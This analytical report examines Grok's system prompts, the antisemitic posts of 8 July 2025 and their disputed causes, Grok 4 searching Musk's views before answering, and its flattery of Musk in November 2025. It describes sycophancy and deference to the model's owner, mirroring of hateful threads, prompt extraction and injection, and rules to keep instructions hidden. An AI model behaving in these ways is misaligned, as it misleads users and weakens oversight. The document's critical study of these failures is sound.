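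A toy calculation shows how the presumption of bias could reverse a conclusion. Suppose Grok finds four newspaper reports against a claim and ten posts on X for it. If each report counts as much as three posts, the claim loses by 12 to 10. If the presumption reduces each report to the weight of one post, the claim wins by 10 to 4. An instruction to distrust one kind of source and not its rivals pushes a language model in the same direction, although models don't add up their sources this way. The mid-July wording corrected the imbalance by extending the presumption to X users, but the imbalance is back in the September copy.

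The phrase "politically incorrect" also makes the permission one-sided. It usually describes remarks that offend progressive opinion, and few people would apply it to Grok's reply about Trump, Musk and the floods, though that reply annoyed conservatives. xAI could instead have asked for any well-supported claim, regardless of who dislikes it. Logically, the two instructions overlap almost entirely, since both allow claims that are true but unwelcome. But language models also respond to emphasis, and Kröger and Barkett cite research in which small changes to a prompt altered both the tone and the substance of the answers.

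xAI wrote "No need to repeat this to the user" next to the presumption of bias, and it told Grok never to mention its instructions unless someone asked directly. A user who saw Grok dismiss a newspaper's account had no sign that the dismissal came from xAI's instructions, unless they read them on GitHub.

### The "non-partisan viewpoint"

The mid-July revision also added a line that points towards political reticence, and the September copy still included it. When a user asks a "subjective political question forcing a certain format or partisan response", the line allows Grok to ignore the user's restrictions and "pursue a truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint".

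The line suits questions like one that testers put to Grok 4 that month, which demanded a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine. Any single word would either take a side or evade the question, so Grok should be allowed to write a paragraph. OpenAI's 2025 rules had the model accept a similar restriction in the example about misgendering and nuclear war, but that question had a plainly right answer.

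The safeguard is narrow because it applies only when the user tries to force the answer, and even then Grok "may" depart from the user's restrictions but need not. Politely asking what Grok thinks of abortion doesn't trigger it. It also doesn't require Grok to withhold a verdict. A "non-partisan viewpoint" could mean a summary of both sides or Grok's own conclusion, reached without loyalty to a party. xAI added another line that same week to stop the model consulting Musk, and it asked there for "your own reasoned perspective", which is closer to an invitation to give an opinion. The two lines leave it unclear whether Grok should take sides on a question of values if it believes it has reasoned fairly.

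### Where the published text and the live prompt parted

On 9 July NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported that Grok's behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend update, and quoted the "politically incorrect" line. The next day, Willison's best guess was that this line and the presumption of media bias had together caused the behaviour. On 12 July xAI blamed other lines, which had never been in its repository. Whichever explanation is right, reporters and researchers had spent four days examining only part of Grok's instructions. Partial disclosure can create misplaced confidence, because people who know that they can't see a prompt are less likely to blame the wrong sentence.

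Willison concluded that xAI was updating the repository by hand and that this was "clearly not adequate for the job". He suggested having the public copy update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. After the July failure, xAI pledged to publish the @grok bot's new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), although it had already made much the same pledge in May.

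That week also raised doubts about Grok 4 Heavy, the version sold to subscribers for $300 a month. It refused to show one user its system prompt, and answered yes when asked whether the prompt told it to refuse. Willison first took this as a retreat from Babuschkin's stated policy. He then added that a display fault might be the cause, and that a prompt another user extracted might have been ordinary Grok 4's, found through a web search. The personas were another gap, since 404 Media reported on the "crazy conspiracist" prompt because Grok had exposed it, not because xAI had announced it.

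### Where the public record stops

In the autumn of 2025, SpaceXAI's page for the repository listed 46 open issues (comments or complaints from the public) and 25 proposed edits. Updates stopped that November. By the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts by xai-org*, a page that tracks activity on GitHub projects, rated the repository "Inactive".

The company has since released Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, but the published record doesn't show whether either model runs under the "politically incorrect" line, the stricter version of it or neither. In 2026, outsiders have had to go back to getting the model to disclose its prompt. *System Prompts Leaks*, a collection of such prompts, includes those for Grok 4.2 and its various personalities, though the model may have misreported its own instructions.

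SpaceXAI still publishes some prompts. In July 2026 it released the source code of Grok Build, its coding agent, including the prompts. Willison (2026) found it odd that a prompt for the helper agents forbids the model to reveal its system prompt, which anyone can now read in the code. But a coding agent's prompts show little about how Grok answers questions about immigration.

Anthropic's record is easier to follow. Willison (2025) could quote a passage about how Claude should respond to rude users and identify 19 November 2025 as the day Anthropic added it to the prompts of two existing models. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word that the published text is the one in use.

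### Testing for a hidden change

Kröger and Barkett tested a way to check from outside. They adapted a method that other researchers had built to find out whether someone had copied a company's secret prompt, and it requires nothing but the model's answers. The tester puts the same *n* questions to the model at two different times, collecting *k* answers to each question every time. Software turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Averaging the lists gives one vector for the earlier answers, μ₁, and one for the later answers, μ₂, and the tester measures how similar they are:

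s = cos(μ₁, μ₂)

To judge whether *s* is unusually low, the tester pools the earlier and later answers to each question, splits them at random into two new groups and recomputes the similarity, repeating this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "earlier" and "later" are arbitrary, and the real split should look like any of the random ones. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a similarity of *s* or lower. The test reports a change when the p-value is below 0.05.

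They tried this on Grok 4 with five general questions on topics such as prayer in schools and whether companies should take political stances. They used xAI's published prompt, including its "politically incorrect" line, as the neutral baseline. For comparison, they wrote a version that favoured limited government and "Judeo-Christian ethics". The test detected all 37 altered cases and raised no false alarms in the 13 where the prompt was unchanged.

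However, the altered prompt had new wording in half a dozen places, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would detect a smaller change, such as xAI dropping a phrase like "with empirical evidence". The method can also be too sensitive, since even a typing error in a prompt may shift the answers enough to trigger it. It would be harder to use on X, where the bot's answers change with the news and the thread even when its prompt stays the same.

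The same test could check whether a published prompt is the one in use. A tester would give the published text to the model through the API and compare the answers with those from the app. A federal agency that obtained a vendor's system prompt under the December 2025 memorandum might want to run this test. If the answers differed, the agency would still have to ask the vendor why, since the cause could be a hidden line in the prompt or just the app's search tools.

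## The antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 and their disputed causes

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July 2025, xAI updated the software that prepares text for the @grok bot. Engadget reported that, according to xAI, the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. In New York, this was from about 2 a.m. to 6 p.m. on Tuesday 8 July.

### What the bot posted

One of the best-known exchanges began when a troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg described children who had died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas as "future fascists". Grok answered that people with surnames like Steinberg kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism, "especially the anti-white variety". It also used the phrase "every damn time", which antisemites post when someone in the news has a Jewish surname.

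A user then asked which twentieth-century figure would be best suited to deal with this problem, and Grok named Hitler. When someone asked why he would be effective, Grok described rounding people up, stripping them of their rights and sending them to camps, and recommended the method because it was total (quoted in Czopek). Grok also embraced the name "MechaHitler", a robotic Hitler from a 1992 video game. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) quoted another post, in which Grok praised the "white man" for innovation and for "not bending to PC nonsense".

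The only public figure for the scale of the posting comes from Congress. In a letter to Musk released by Senator Hickenlooper's office (2025), members of the bipartisan task forces on antisemitism and their colleagues wrote that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope over 100 times in an hour. They didn't explain how they had counted or name the trope, though "every damn time" is the most likely candidate.

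### Deletions, apology and official reactions

xAI later wrote that it had noticed the problem "on the morning of July 8". If so, it left the bot running for at least three more hours. Around 6 p.m. Eastern time, Grok described its earlier posts as an error "from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. An hour later the account posted that xAI was removing the posts. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), the statement added that xAI "is training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it to "quickly identify and update the model". xAI deleted posts and for a time let the bot reply only with images.

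Early on 12 July, New York time, xAI apologised for "the horrific behavior that many experienced". It attributed the behaviour to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model does. It said an update had restored old instructions that should no longer have been in use. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) also reports xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI said it had removed the old code and reorganised the whole system.

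By then the public had heard three explanations in four days. Grok's replies had attributed the posts to an earlier version of the model, Musk had blamed users who manipulated the bot, and xAI was now blaming its own instructions. Grok's explanation deserves little weight, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of why it produced a given reply.

Grok's offensive posts that week also targeted politicians. Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after the bot insulted President Erdogan, and Poland said it would report Grok to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) mentions both disputes.

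The congressional letter followed on 21 July. Its sixteen signatories gave xAI until 11 August to explain how it tests Grok before an update and whether it had seen warning signs before the May and July incidents. They also asked whether xAI planned any version of Grok, such as a "conspiracy" one, in which antisemitic comments would count as a feature. The question was fair, since xAI had written a "crazy conspiracist" persona for Grok.

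### Four explanations and what each predicts

The dates don't settle the cause, because xAI made several changes within days of each other. The main explanations do make different predictions, though.

| Explanation | Timing | Content of the posts | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published "politically incorrect" line | Starts when xAI begins using the line | Unpopular claims with evidence, or a show of it | Similar posts wherever the line is in use, including in Grok 4 |
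| The three unpublished lines | Confined to the 16 hours of the update | Replies that pick up the mood and views of their thread | Stops once xAI removes the lines |
| A bot "too compliant" with users | Whenever users try to manipulate it | Whatever users want, from any political side | Continues until xAI makes the bot harder to manipulate |
| Weak post-training | Whenever a prompt or thread invites it | Hatred that other companies' models would refuse to write under the same prompt | Returns under other prompts |

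More than one of these can be true.

### The published line and the comparison with Grok 4

The "politically incorrect" line had been in xAI's public file for about 31 hours when the software update went live. Grok produced some offensive replies that weekend, including the one about Jewish film executives, but reporters date the surge of posts to 8 July. The delay suggests, though not conclusively, that the line alone was not enough to cause the surge. xAI may have started using the line before or after publishing it.

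The content doesn't fit a literal reading of the line either, because the line covers claims that are "well substantiated" and no evidence could substantiate the view that Hitler should deal with people named Steinberg. But a language model may not follow an instruction literally. Mahadevan told Czopek that if "you turn the dial for politically incorrect", a flood of politically incorrect posts will follow. People on X often use "politically incorrect" to introduce bigotry, so the phrase could have made bigoted text more likely despite the requirement that claims be well substantiated.

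Grok 4 offers a rough test of whether the line was enough on its own to produce praise of Hitler. xAI launched the model on the night of 9 July with the same line in its prompt. If the line were enough, Grok 4's users should have seen a good deal of such praise, but nothing comparable to the 8 July posts seems to have followed. The new model did sometimes give "MechaHitler" as its surname, but xAI attributed this to web searches that turned up the meme.

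The comparison has two large confounds. Grok 4 was a different model, one that always reasoned before it answered, so it had more opportunity to detect unfounded claims. It was also a different product, which people used in the app or through the API, mostly in private, with no hostile thread to join and no audience. Bad answers were therefore less likely in that setting, and any that did occur were less likely to become public.

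The repaired @grok bot is a closer comparison, because xAI soon restored its permission to make politically incorrect claims, and it did not produce another large number of antisemitic posts. However, the restored line required empirical evidence, the old instructions were gone, and xAI had said it was blocking hate speech before it appeared. The published line was therefore probably not enough by itself to cause the 8 July posts, but it may have contributed in combination with the bot's other instructions.

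### Removing instructions one at a time

xAI said it had found the cause through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes. Suppose engineers run the bot on a fixed set of threads with a set of instructions *S*, and call the share of hateful replies *r*(*S*). They then delete instruction *i* and run it again. The effect of that instruction is

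Δᵢ = *r*(*S*) − *r*(*S* without *i*)

A large drop marks the line as one that mattered. By this kind of test xAI identified three:

- One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- Another read: "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response."
- The last began: "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

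According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

This is the most specific of the four explanations, and the timing fits it well. The fact that the posts stopped does little to favor it over the others. On the same evening xAI also took the bot offline, deleted the published "politically incorrect" line and announced its ban on hate speech, so all four explanations predict that the posts would stop.

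Ablation can also miss a cause when two instructions have the same effect. If either of two lines is enough to make 4 per cent of replies hateful, deleting one changes nothing because the other is still there, so a test that deletes one line at a time wrongly clears both. The published permission to be politically incorrect and the unpublished encouragement to offend the politically correct are similar enough that xAI could have tested the published line, seen little change and wrongly concluded that it was harmless. The company has not released its rates, its test threads or the list of lines it cleared, so outsiders cannot check this.

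If the instructions were "deprecated", xAI had presumably run the bot with them before, apparently without similar posts. Something else must then have been different on 8 July, perhaps a newer version of the model, the published line or the anger on X after the Texas flood. xAI didn't say when it had last used the old instructions.

Even if xAI's account is right, it doesn't rule out the idea behind the published line as a cause. The instruction not to fear offending people encourages the same boldness as that line, but without requiring evidence.

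### Candour and mirroring

The instruction to reflect a post's tone and context is a different matter, because it has nothing to do with evidence. In the notation used earlier for Grok's answers, take two threads, *t*₁ and *t*₂, that contain the same facts but differ in mood. On a question of fact, a candid model should satisfy

p_θ(*a* | *s*, *t*₁, *r*, *q*) ≈ p_θ(*a* | *s*, *t*₂, *r*, *q*)

at least for the substance of the answer. Someone who asks how many Jews the Nazis murdered should get the same number under a museum's post as under a Holocaust denier's. An instruction to match the thread pushes the two sides of that equation apart. It is a recipe for accommodation, with the thread in place of the individual user.

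Copying someone's style can be harmless. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than a million posts from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. In one thread, a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then swore at Grok. Grok swore back but correctly explained that heat was acting on the muscle proteins. On 8 July, according to xAI, Grok was copying the opinions in a thread as well as its tone.

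Mirroring can't fully explain the posts. The Steinberg account had mocked dead children while posing as a left-wing activist. A bot that copied that post would have mocked the children too, but Grok attacked the poster's surname with an antisemitic meme. It may have been mirroring the angry users around the post, but it had to have learned the meme somewhere, most likely from X, and nothing in its training or prompt stopped it from using the meme.

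### "Too compliant to user prompts"

Musk's explanation fits the question about Hitler, which invited Grok to treat Jews as a problem to be solved. It also fits the insults to Turkish and Polish politicians, since users in different countries wanted different things. A single fixed ideology would explain that mixture less naturally.

But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared unprompted, though this may only mean that the user's own question was innocent while the rest of the thread was hostile. The timing is harder for Musk to explain. Users had been trying to manipulate Grok for months, so their efforts can't account for a sudden surge on one particular day. In its apology, xAI in effect explained the timing by blaming its own instructions for making Grok follow the thread. If that is right, Grok's compliance was a symptom of the fault, and why it was so compliant still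 has to be explained.

The posts that Migliarini and colleagues gathered show the same weakness in milder form. Software flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09 per cent) as toxic, and three people then read them all. Most were obscene or casually rude. They tended to occur when users asked Grok to play a character, or when users were abusive and Grok answered in kind. Grok sometimes rejected a prompt's premise. When a user asked how a cartoon heroine would handle "Jewish subversion", it replied that the phrase didn't belong in her world and that she had no time for "conspiracy stuff".

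That 0.09 per cent is a poor measure of what happened on 8 July. The software found no identity attacks in a period that included Grok's praise of Hitler. xAI had deleted many of the posts before anyone could collect them, so Migliarini and colleagues call their figure a lower bound. They had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, or roughly 400 for the whole 16-hour episode. Software that looks for abusive words may also not flag a phrase like "every damn time".

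Grok was still easy to manipulate a year later. In August 2026, users got it to make false accusations against Musk and call for his killing by putting the claims in their own X profiles. Grok's later replies attributed this to a prompt injection and called the accusations baseless, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026). Since the target was xAI's owner, a right-wing slant in the prompt can hardly be the reason. Rehberger had reported a similar weakness to xAI in 2024, but the company closed his reports as "Informational".

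### Could the same prompt have done this to another model?

In *14 posts tagged "grok"*, Willison quotes Ian Bicking, who calls it "very credulous" to blame the July posts on a prompt. Bicking's reason is that other companies' models don't produce Nazi content after a small edit to their prompts.

An experimenter could test Bicking's claim simply by running a sample of the 8 July threads through Grok 3 and several competing models, with and without the three lines. If Bicking is right, the lines should sharply raise the rate of hateful replies in Grok and hardly change it in the others. No such comparison appears to have been published, so the evidence is indirect.

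xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the language model doesn't answer him. It is probably true that the update left the weights alone. But a model with better training might have read the same three lines and still declined to praise Hitler. Musk himself seemed to be thinking about training a day after the apology. He wrote on X that the internet held a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a "much smaller mountain" of the right-wing kind. If he meant this as a comment on Grok's troubles, he was locating at least part of them in the data.

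Outsiders can't examine that data. The *xAI Transparency Report* from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that grades AI developers on disclosure, scores xAI zero on explaining how it trains on data from its own products. It is therefore unclear whether the "politically incorrect" facts that Musk requested in June were ever used to train Grok, let alone before 8 July.

What Grok wrote at other times supports Bicking's view. It expressed scepticism about the Holocaust death toll in May, two months before the update. In November 2025, four months after xAI removed the three lines, it repeated a standard claim of Holocaust deniers, writing in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". Adamson (2025), in *France investigates Elon Musk's Grok chatbot over Holocaust denial claims*, adds that Grok listed Jewish public figures. Grok's answers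 about Auschwitz were accurate again by 21 November.

The Jewish Chronicle (2025) reported that the bot had been commenting under a post about a French neo-Nazi, so the thread may have influenced it again. If so, deleting the instruction to mirror a thread had not stopped the bot from doing so. The reply also sounded technically authoritative because it referred to building plans and ventilation. xAI's stricter wording from July, which requires empirical evidence, offers little protection against that kind of falsehood, because deniers have long presented their claims as engineering.

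One reply is far fewer than a hundred an hour, and xAI's repair may well have ended the mass posting even if it left the underlying weakness in place. Single posts can also support the opposite conclusion. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok criticised Musk for his friendly exchanges with a Nazi account on X. Comparing Grok with other models requires giving them all the same requests.

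The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, ranked Grok last of six models in *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). ADL researchers ran more than 25,000 chats with the models between August and October 2025. The chats included survey questions, open-ended questions, longer conversations, and requests to summarise documents and interpret images. They were meant to resemble those of ordinary users rather than people determined to cause trouble.

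| Model | ADL score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Claude | 80 |
| ChatGPT | 57 |
| DeepSeek | 50 |
| Gemini | 49 |
| Llama | 31 |
| Grok | 21 |

JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem* reports these scores, which were high for models that refused antisemitic requests and explained why, and low for models that complied. Grok's score of 21 therefore suggests that it complies too often, which is close to what Musk had complained about in July. His explanation and Bicking's largely overlap here, since developers use post-training to teach a model when not to comply.

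ADL's scores combine Grok's responses to classic antisemitic tropes with its responses to anti-Zionist and extremist material. Rejecting the claim that Jews control the banks is a matter of candour, but some questions about Zionism depend on values, and people dispute where criticism of Israel becomes antisemitism. A score for the classic tropes alone would be a better guide to the July failure. ADL also tested Grok after xAI had launched a new model, so the result provides little direct evidence about Grok 3.

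The results also do not fully support Bicking's claim about other companies. All six models had gaps, and ADL found that some of them wrote antisemitic video scripts in response to fairly straightforward requests. Llama scored only ten points above Grok but had no incident like that of 8 July. Low resistance to hateful requests may be a precondition for such an incident, but it is evidently not enough. Much of the remaining cause was that Grok answered strangers in public under instructions to be bold and match their mood.

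The ADL ran a smaller test in March 2026, during the war with Iran, of 800 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The Jerusalem Post's *World's top AI platforms ignore or deny antisemitism in Persian* (2026) reported that all four were worse at rejecting antisemitic claims in Persian than in English. Grok's particular weakness was its sources, which included a Star Trek fan's X account and another that appeared to impersonate Iran's supreme leader. That problem lies in search, so neither better post-training nor a rewritten line about political correctness would fully fix it.

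The July posts most likely had a combination of causes. The old instructions probably triggered them, since nothing else matches the 16 hours so closely. The instructions could have this effect because xAI had not trained Grok to resist that kind of pressure, and the later failures suggest that it still hadn't done so by November. The role of the published line is the hardest to judge. It may have contributed, but the case against it rests mostly on the fact that it was public that week, while the instructions xAI later blamed were not.

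### The French inquiry

France is the one country where Grok's antisemitic output has become part of a criminal case. Contesting the reality of Nazi crimes is an offence there. In November 2025 several ministers reported the Auschwitz post to the Paris prosecutor, and two human-rights groups filed a complaint. The prosecutor's office added the post to an existing investigation of X and told the Associated Press that "the functioning of the AI will be examined". The European Commission also called some of Grok's output "appalling" that November.

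Police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Musk failed to appear for questioning on 20 April, and in May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which in French procedure comes before any decision on a trial. Most of the suspected offences concern sexual images and the handling of data, but *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X* (Hendrix, 2026) also lists the contesting of crimes against humanity "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok". X denies wrongdoing, and Musk has called the investigation politically motivated.

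At the end of August 2026, Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, this time in a forthcoming book (Noude, 2026, *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*). The judges can seek records that xAI has never published. For the Auschwitz post, the useful records would be the bot's full prompt that day, the search results it received and the tests xAI had run since July.

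## Why Grok looked up Elon Musk's opinions

Grok 4 writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and in July 2025 the app showed users those steps and any searches it ran. Within a day or so of the release on 9 July, people on X were sharing screenshots with Musk's name in them. Simon Willison heard about this from the data scientist Jeremy Howard, bought a subscription and reproduced the search for Musk's opinions on his first attempt.

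### The one-word question

Willison asked Grok, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." He admitted this was a gotcha question, but he was more interested in what Grok did before answering.

Grok first noted that the user wanted a one-word answer. It then wrote that it had no personal opinions but was "built to seek truth", and that a search might help because the subject was controversial. It searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict, and searched Musk's own X account for posts that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts. Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer", before it answered "Israel".

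The searches are better evidence than the notes around them, because the software carried them out. The notes are text the model generated, and they may leave out or misdescribe what determined the answer. Neither proves that Musk's posts changed the answer. Testing that would have required asking the question many times with his posts available and many times with them blocked.

In Howard's test, 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about Israel and Palestine referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. Yet Grok 4's prompt told it to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* reported that in another user's test, Grok wrote that "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". The Decoder noted that users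 found similar searches on abortion, the First Amendment and American immigration policy, but that a question about the best type of mango produced no reference to Musk.

Grok's behaviour was inconsistent even on the original question. When one user asked it in the same words, Grok looked for its own earlier statements instead of Musk's. It searched X for its own posts about the conflict, found no recent ones, then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict" and answered "Palestine", with a flag.

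The same user pointed out that changing "who do you support" to "who should one support" could produce a very different result. When Willison tried this, Grok ignored the one-word limit, searched the web three times and X twice, and wrote a long answer with a table of arguments for each side.

These are single runs, and language models vary from one run to the next. If Grok 4 searched for Musk three times out of four regardless of wording, it would still skip the search in a quarter of runs, so the difference here could be chance. Nobody seems to have published a rate for either wording. The change from "you" to "one" is a good clue to the cause, but these runs don't measure its effect.

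### Whose opinion Grok went looking for

xAI does not appear to have told Grok to consult Musk. Willison asked Grok for its system prompt and then for the full instructions to its search tool, and neither text mentioned Musk. Grok also told the news agency AFP that consulting him was "not a default or mandated step", according to eNCA's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*. This evidence is not conclusive, since xAI had been running unpublished instructions on the @grok bot that same week. But a hidden instruction to consult Musk would not easily explain why Grok sometimes searched for its own past statements instead.

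Willison's best guess was that nobody had ordered the searches. Grok's prompt identified it as Grok 4, built by xAI, and it had learned in training that Musk owns xAI. When a user demanded an opinion and Grok had none, it looked for the opinion of someone connected with it. On this account, Grok searched in both the "Palestine" and "Israel" runs because it lacked an opinion, and it happened to look in different places.

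That inference can be understood in two ways, one more worrying than the other. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought Grok was taking "you" to mean xAI's leadership, The Journal reported. People often use the word that way, as when a customer asks a shop assistant "do you sell batteries?" and means the shop. If Ringer is right, Grok misunderstood the question, and its main fault was giving Musk's position without saying whose it was.

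Tim Kellogg, the software architect who called the behaviour "baked into the core", suggested instead that Grok had come to treat matching Musk's values as a requirement. AFP's report fits this explanation better. Asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok studied the polls and then Musk's posts. The posts didn't mention the election, so Grok tried to work out what Musk would think, noting that Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision". When AFP asked, "Should we colonize Mars?", Grok searched Musk's latest posts and gave his opinion as its main response, although AFP hadn't asked what "you" think. Musk is an obvious source on Mars, so that search is easier to defend than the one about New York.

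AFP found that Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. Grok would behave this way if it inferred Musk's relevance only when it needed an opinion. This doesn't explain why Grok 4 gave his opinion so much authority. Musk had publicly rebuked Grok for its answer on political violence a few weeks earlier, and a model could learn from text about such episodes that its answers are supposed to satisfy him. It could also learn this through reinforcement learning if xAI's graders preferred answers he would like. Without a system card, outsiders cannot choose between these explanations.

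### The missing surname and the fix

xAI's own explanation, which it posted on 15 July, largely agreed with Willison's. If a user asked "What do you think?", xAI wrote, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. Knowing that it was Grok 4 by xAI, it then searched for what the company or Musk had said, in order "to align itself with the company". That last phrase is closer to Kellogg's reading than to Ringer's. xAI was describing a model that tried to agree with its maker, as well as one that misread a pronoun.

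xAI explained the "MechaHitler" surname at the same time. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the meme about the @grok bot. Within days of the 8 July posts, a different model was reading jokes about them as facts about itself. In both cases Grok lacked something that the question took for granted, and it adopted whatever the search turned up.

xAI dealt with the Musk searches in two steps. By 13 July it had added a comment to the prompt acknowledging that forming preferences from its developers' public statements was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment also promised "a fix to the underlying model". Two days later xAI announced a new instruction. Grok's responses "must stem from your independent analysis", it said, and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If someone asked about such preferences,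 the model was to "provide your own reasoned perspective".

To fix the surname problem, xAI edited a separate prompt file, which Willison (2025) also quotes. It instructed Grok to distrust outside sources, avoid searching, and rely on its "own knowledge and values" when asked about its identity, behaviour or preferences. This edit is stricter than the line about independent analysis, which doesn't forbid Grok to read Musk's posts, since they are legitimate evidence on a subject like SpaceX's plans. "Who do you support?" is a question about preferences, so the surname edit would also rule out searching for an answer to it.

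### What "your own reasoned perspective" can mean

xAI was asking for a perspective from a model that had just written that it had no personal opinions. The simplest way to make sense of this is to treat independence as a property of the answers. In the notation used earlier, let *r*_M be a set of search results that includes Musk's posts and *r*₀ the same set without them. If Grok's view of a question is independent of those posts, then

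p_θ(*a* | *s*, *t*, *r*_M, *q*) ≈ p_θ(*a* | *s*, *t*, *r*₀, *q*)

A tester could check this, and a prompt might achieve it. But the weights θ are the same on both sides, so if training had already tilted them towards Musk's opinions, Grok could pass the test perfectly and still agree with him. That bias would also be harder to detect, because users discovered the July behaviour by reading Grok's searches, and a bias in the weights would not appear there.

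The word "reasoned" helps with questions of fact, since Grok can work out from evidence how many people died in an attack or what a court ruled about a settlement. To answer "Israel" or "Palestine", it also has to decide how much weight to give to security, self-determination, past wrongs and present suffering. A language model gets those weights from its training or its prompt, so a perspective that Grok reaches without consulting Musk may still depend on choices his company made.

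Willison's "who should one support" run shows that independence from Musk does little to guarantee a neutral answer. In the final column of its table, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", Grok wrote that Palestinian leaders had perpetuated the conflict by rejecting partition, and that Israel's precision strikes aim to minimise harm, "though not perfectly". These judgments are disputed, but Grok presented them as the balanced conclusion after setting out both sides.

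A model could still be said to have a perspective, in a modest sense, if it reached the same conclusion across many runs and wordings and could defend it with reasons, even without feelings or convictions. By this standard, Grok 4 had no perspective on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict in July 2025, since it had answered "Israel" to one user and "Palestine" to another.

Political reticence would have been a simpler fix. xAI could have told Grok to say it had no opinion, as OpenAI's 2025 rules told its models to do, and then to set out the arguments. Instead, xAI replaced the opinion Grok took from Musk with one whose origin is harder to trace.

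### The flattery of November 2025

Four months later the @grok bot began praising Musk so extravagantly that it became a joke on X. Asked to choose between Musk and the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and Ryan Leaf in the 1998 NFL draft, it picked Musk "without hesitation". This happened the week xAI released Grok 4.1, according to AI News' *Grok says Elon Musk is better than basically everyone, except Shohei Ohtani* (2025). The bot also rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and smarter than Einstein, and named him the greatest person in modern history. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* adds that the bot said he would make a better communist than Stalin.

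Musk wrote on X that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. Some users were certainly trying to get absurd answers, but The Daily Beast pointed out that many of the prompts were open-ended. Asking Grok to choose a quarterback from three people, including Musk, doesn't push it to pick Musk, who has never played professional football. Musk's explanation also doesn't account for why the praise appeared around the time of the 4.1 update.

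His claim was easy to test by putting another name in the same questions. If Grok had also drafted Jeff Bezos ahead of Manning, it would have been agreeing with whatever joke the user seemed to be making. If it did this only for Musk, it would have been deferring to its owner. The viral screenshots aren't enough to tell which happened, because people shared the answers about Musk.

The flattery seems to have been confined to X. In the private chatbot, Grok rated James's physique above Musk's, according to *Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird*. This suggests that the model's weights alone don't explain the flattery and that something specific to the X bot contributed, such as its prompt, the threads it was replying to or the posts it retrieved. The two products may also have run different versions of the model.

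xAI deleted many of the replies and answered Engadget's questions with "Legacy Media Lies". By Friday 21 November the bot had stopped responding to questions that compared Musk with other people, Henry Moore of the British broadcaster LBC reported. That was evasion, since the question of whether he is fitter than LeBron James has an easy answer.

xAI had apparently still not finished the promised repair to the model. During the episode, CryptoRank found that Grok's public prompt still contained the July comment, which said that a fix to the underlying model was "in the works". Particle.news' *Grok's Founder‑Flattering Answers Lead to Deletions and System‑Prompt Change* reported that xAI updated the prompt on GitHub to limit the bot's use of older posts by Musk and xAI. If so, xAI thought that such posts were part of the problem, as they had been in July. But the repository's last recorded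 update was on 18 November, two days before Musk's statement, so the edit may not have been a response to the jokes.

Grok doesn't always defer to Musk. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reports that in January 2025 an earlier version told users he was not, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies. Landymore reported that Grok criticised him again in November 2026 over his exchanges with a Nazi account. Examples are easy to find in either direction, so a few of them are weak evidence of how Grok usually treats its owner.

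### How models discuss their makers' scandals

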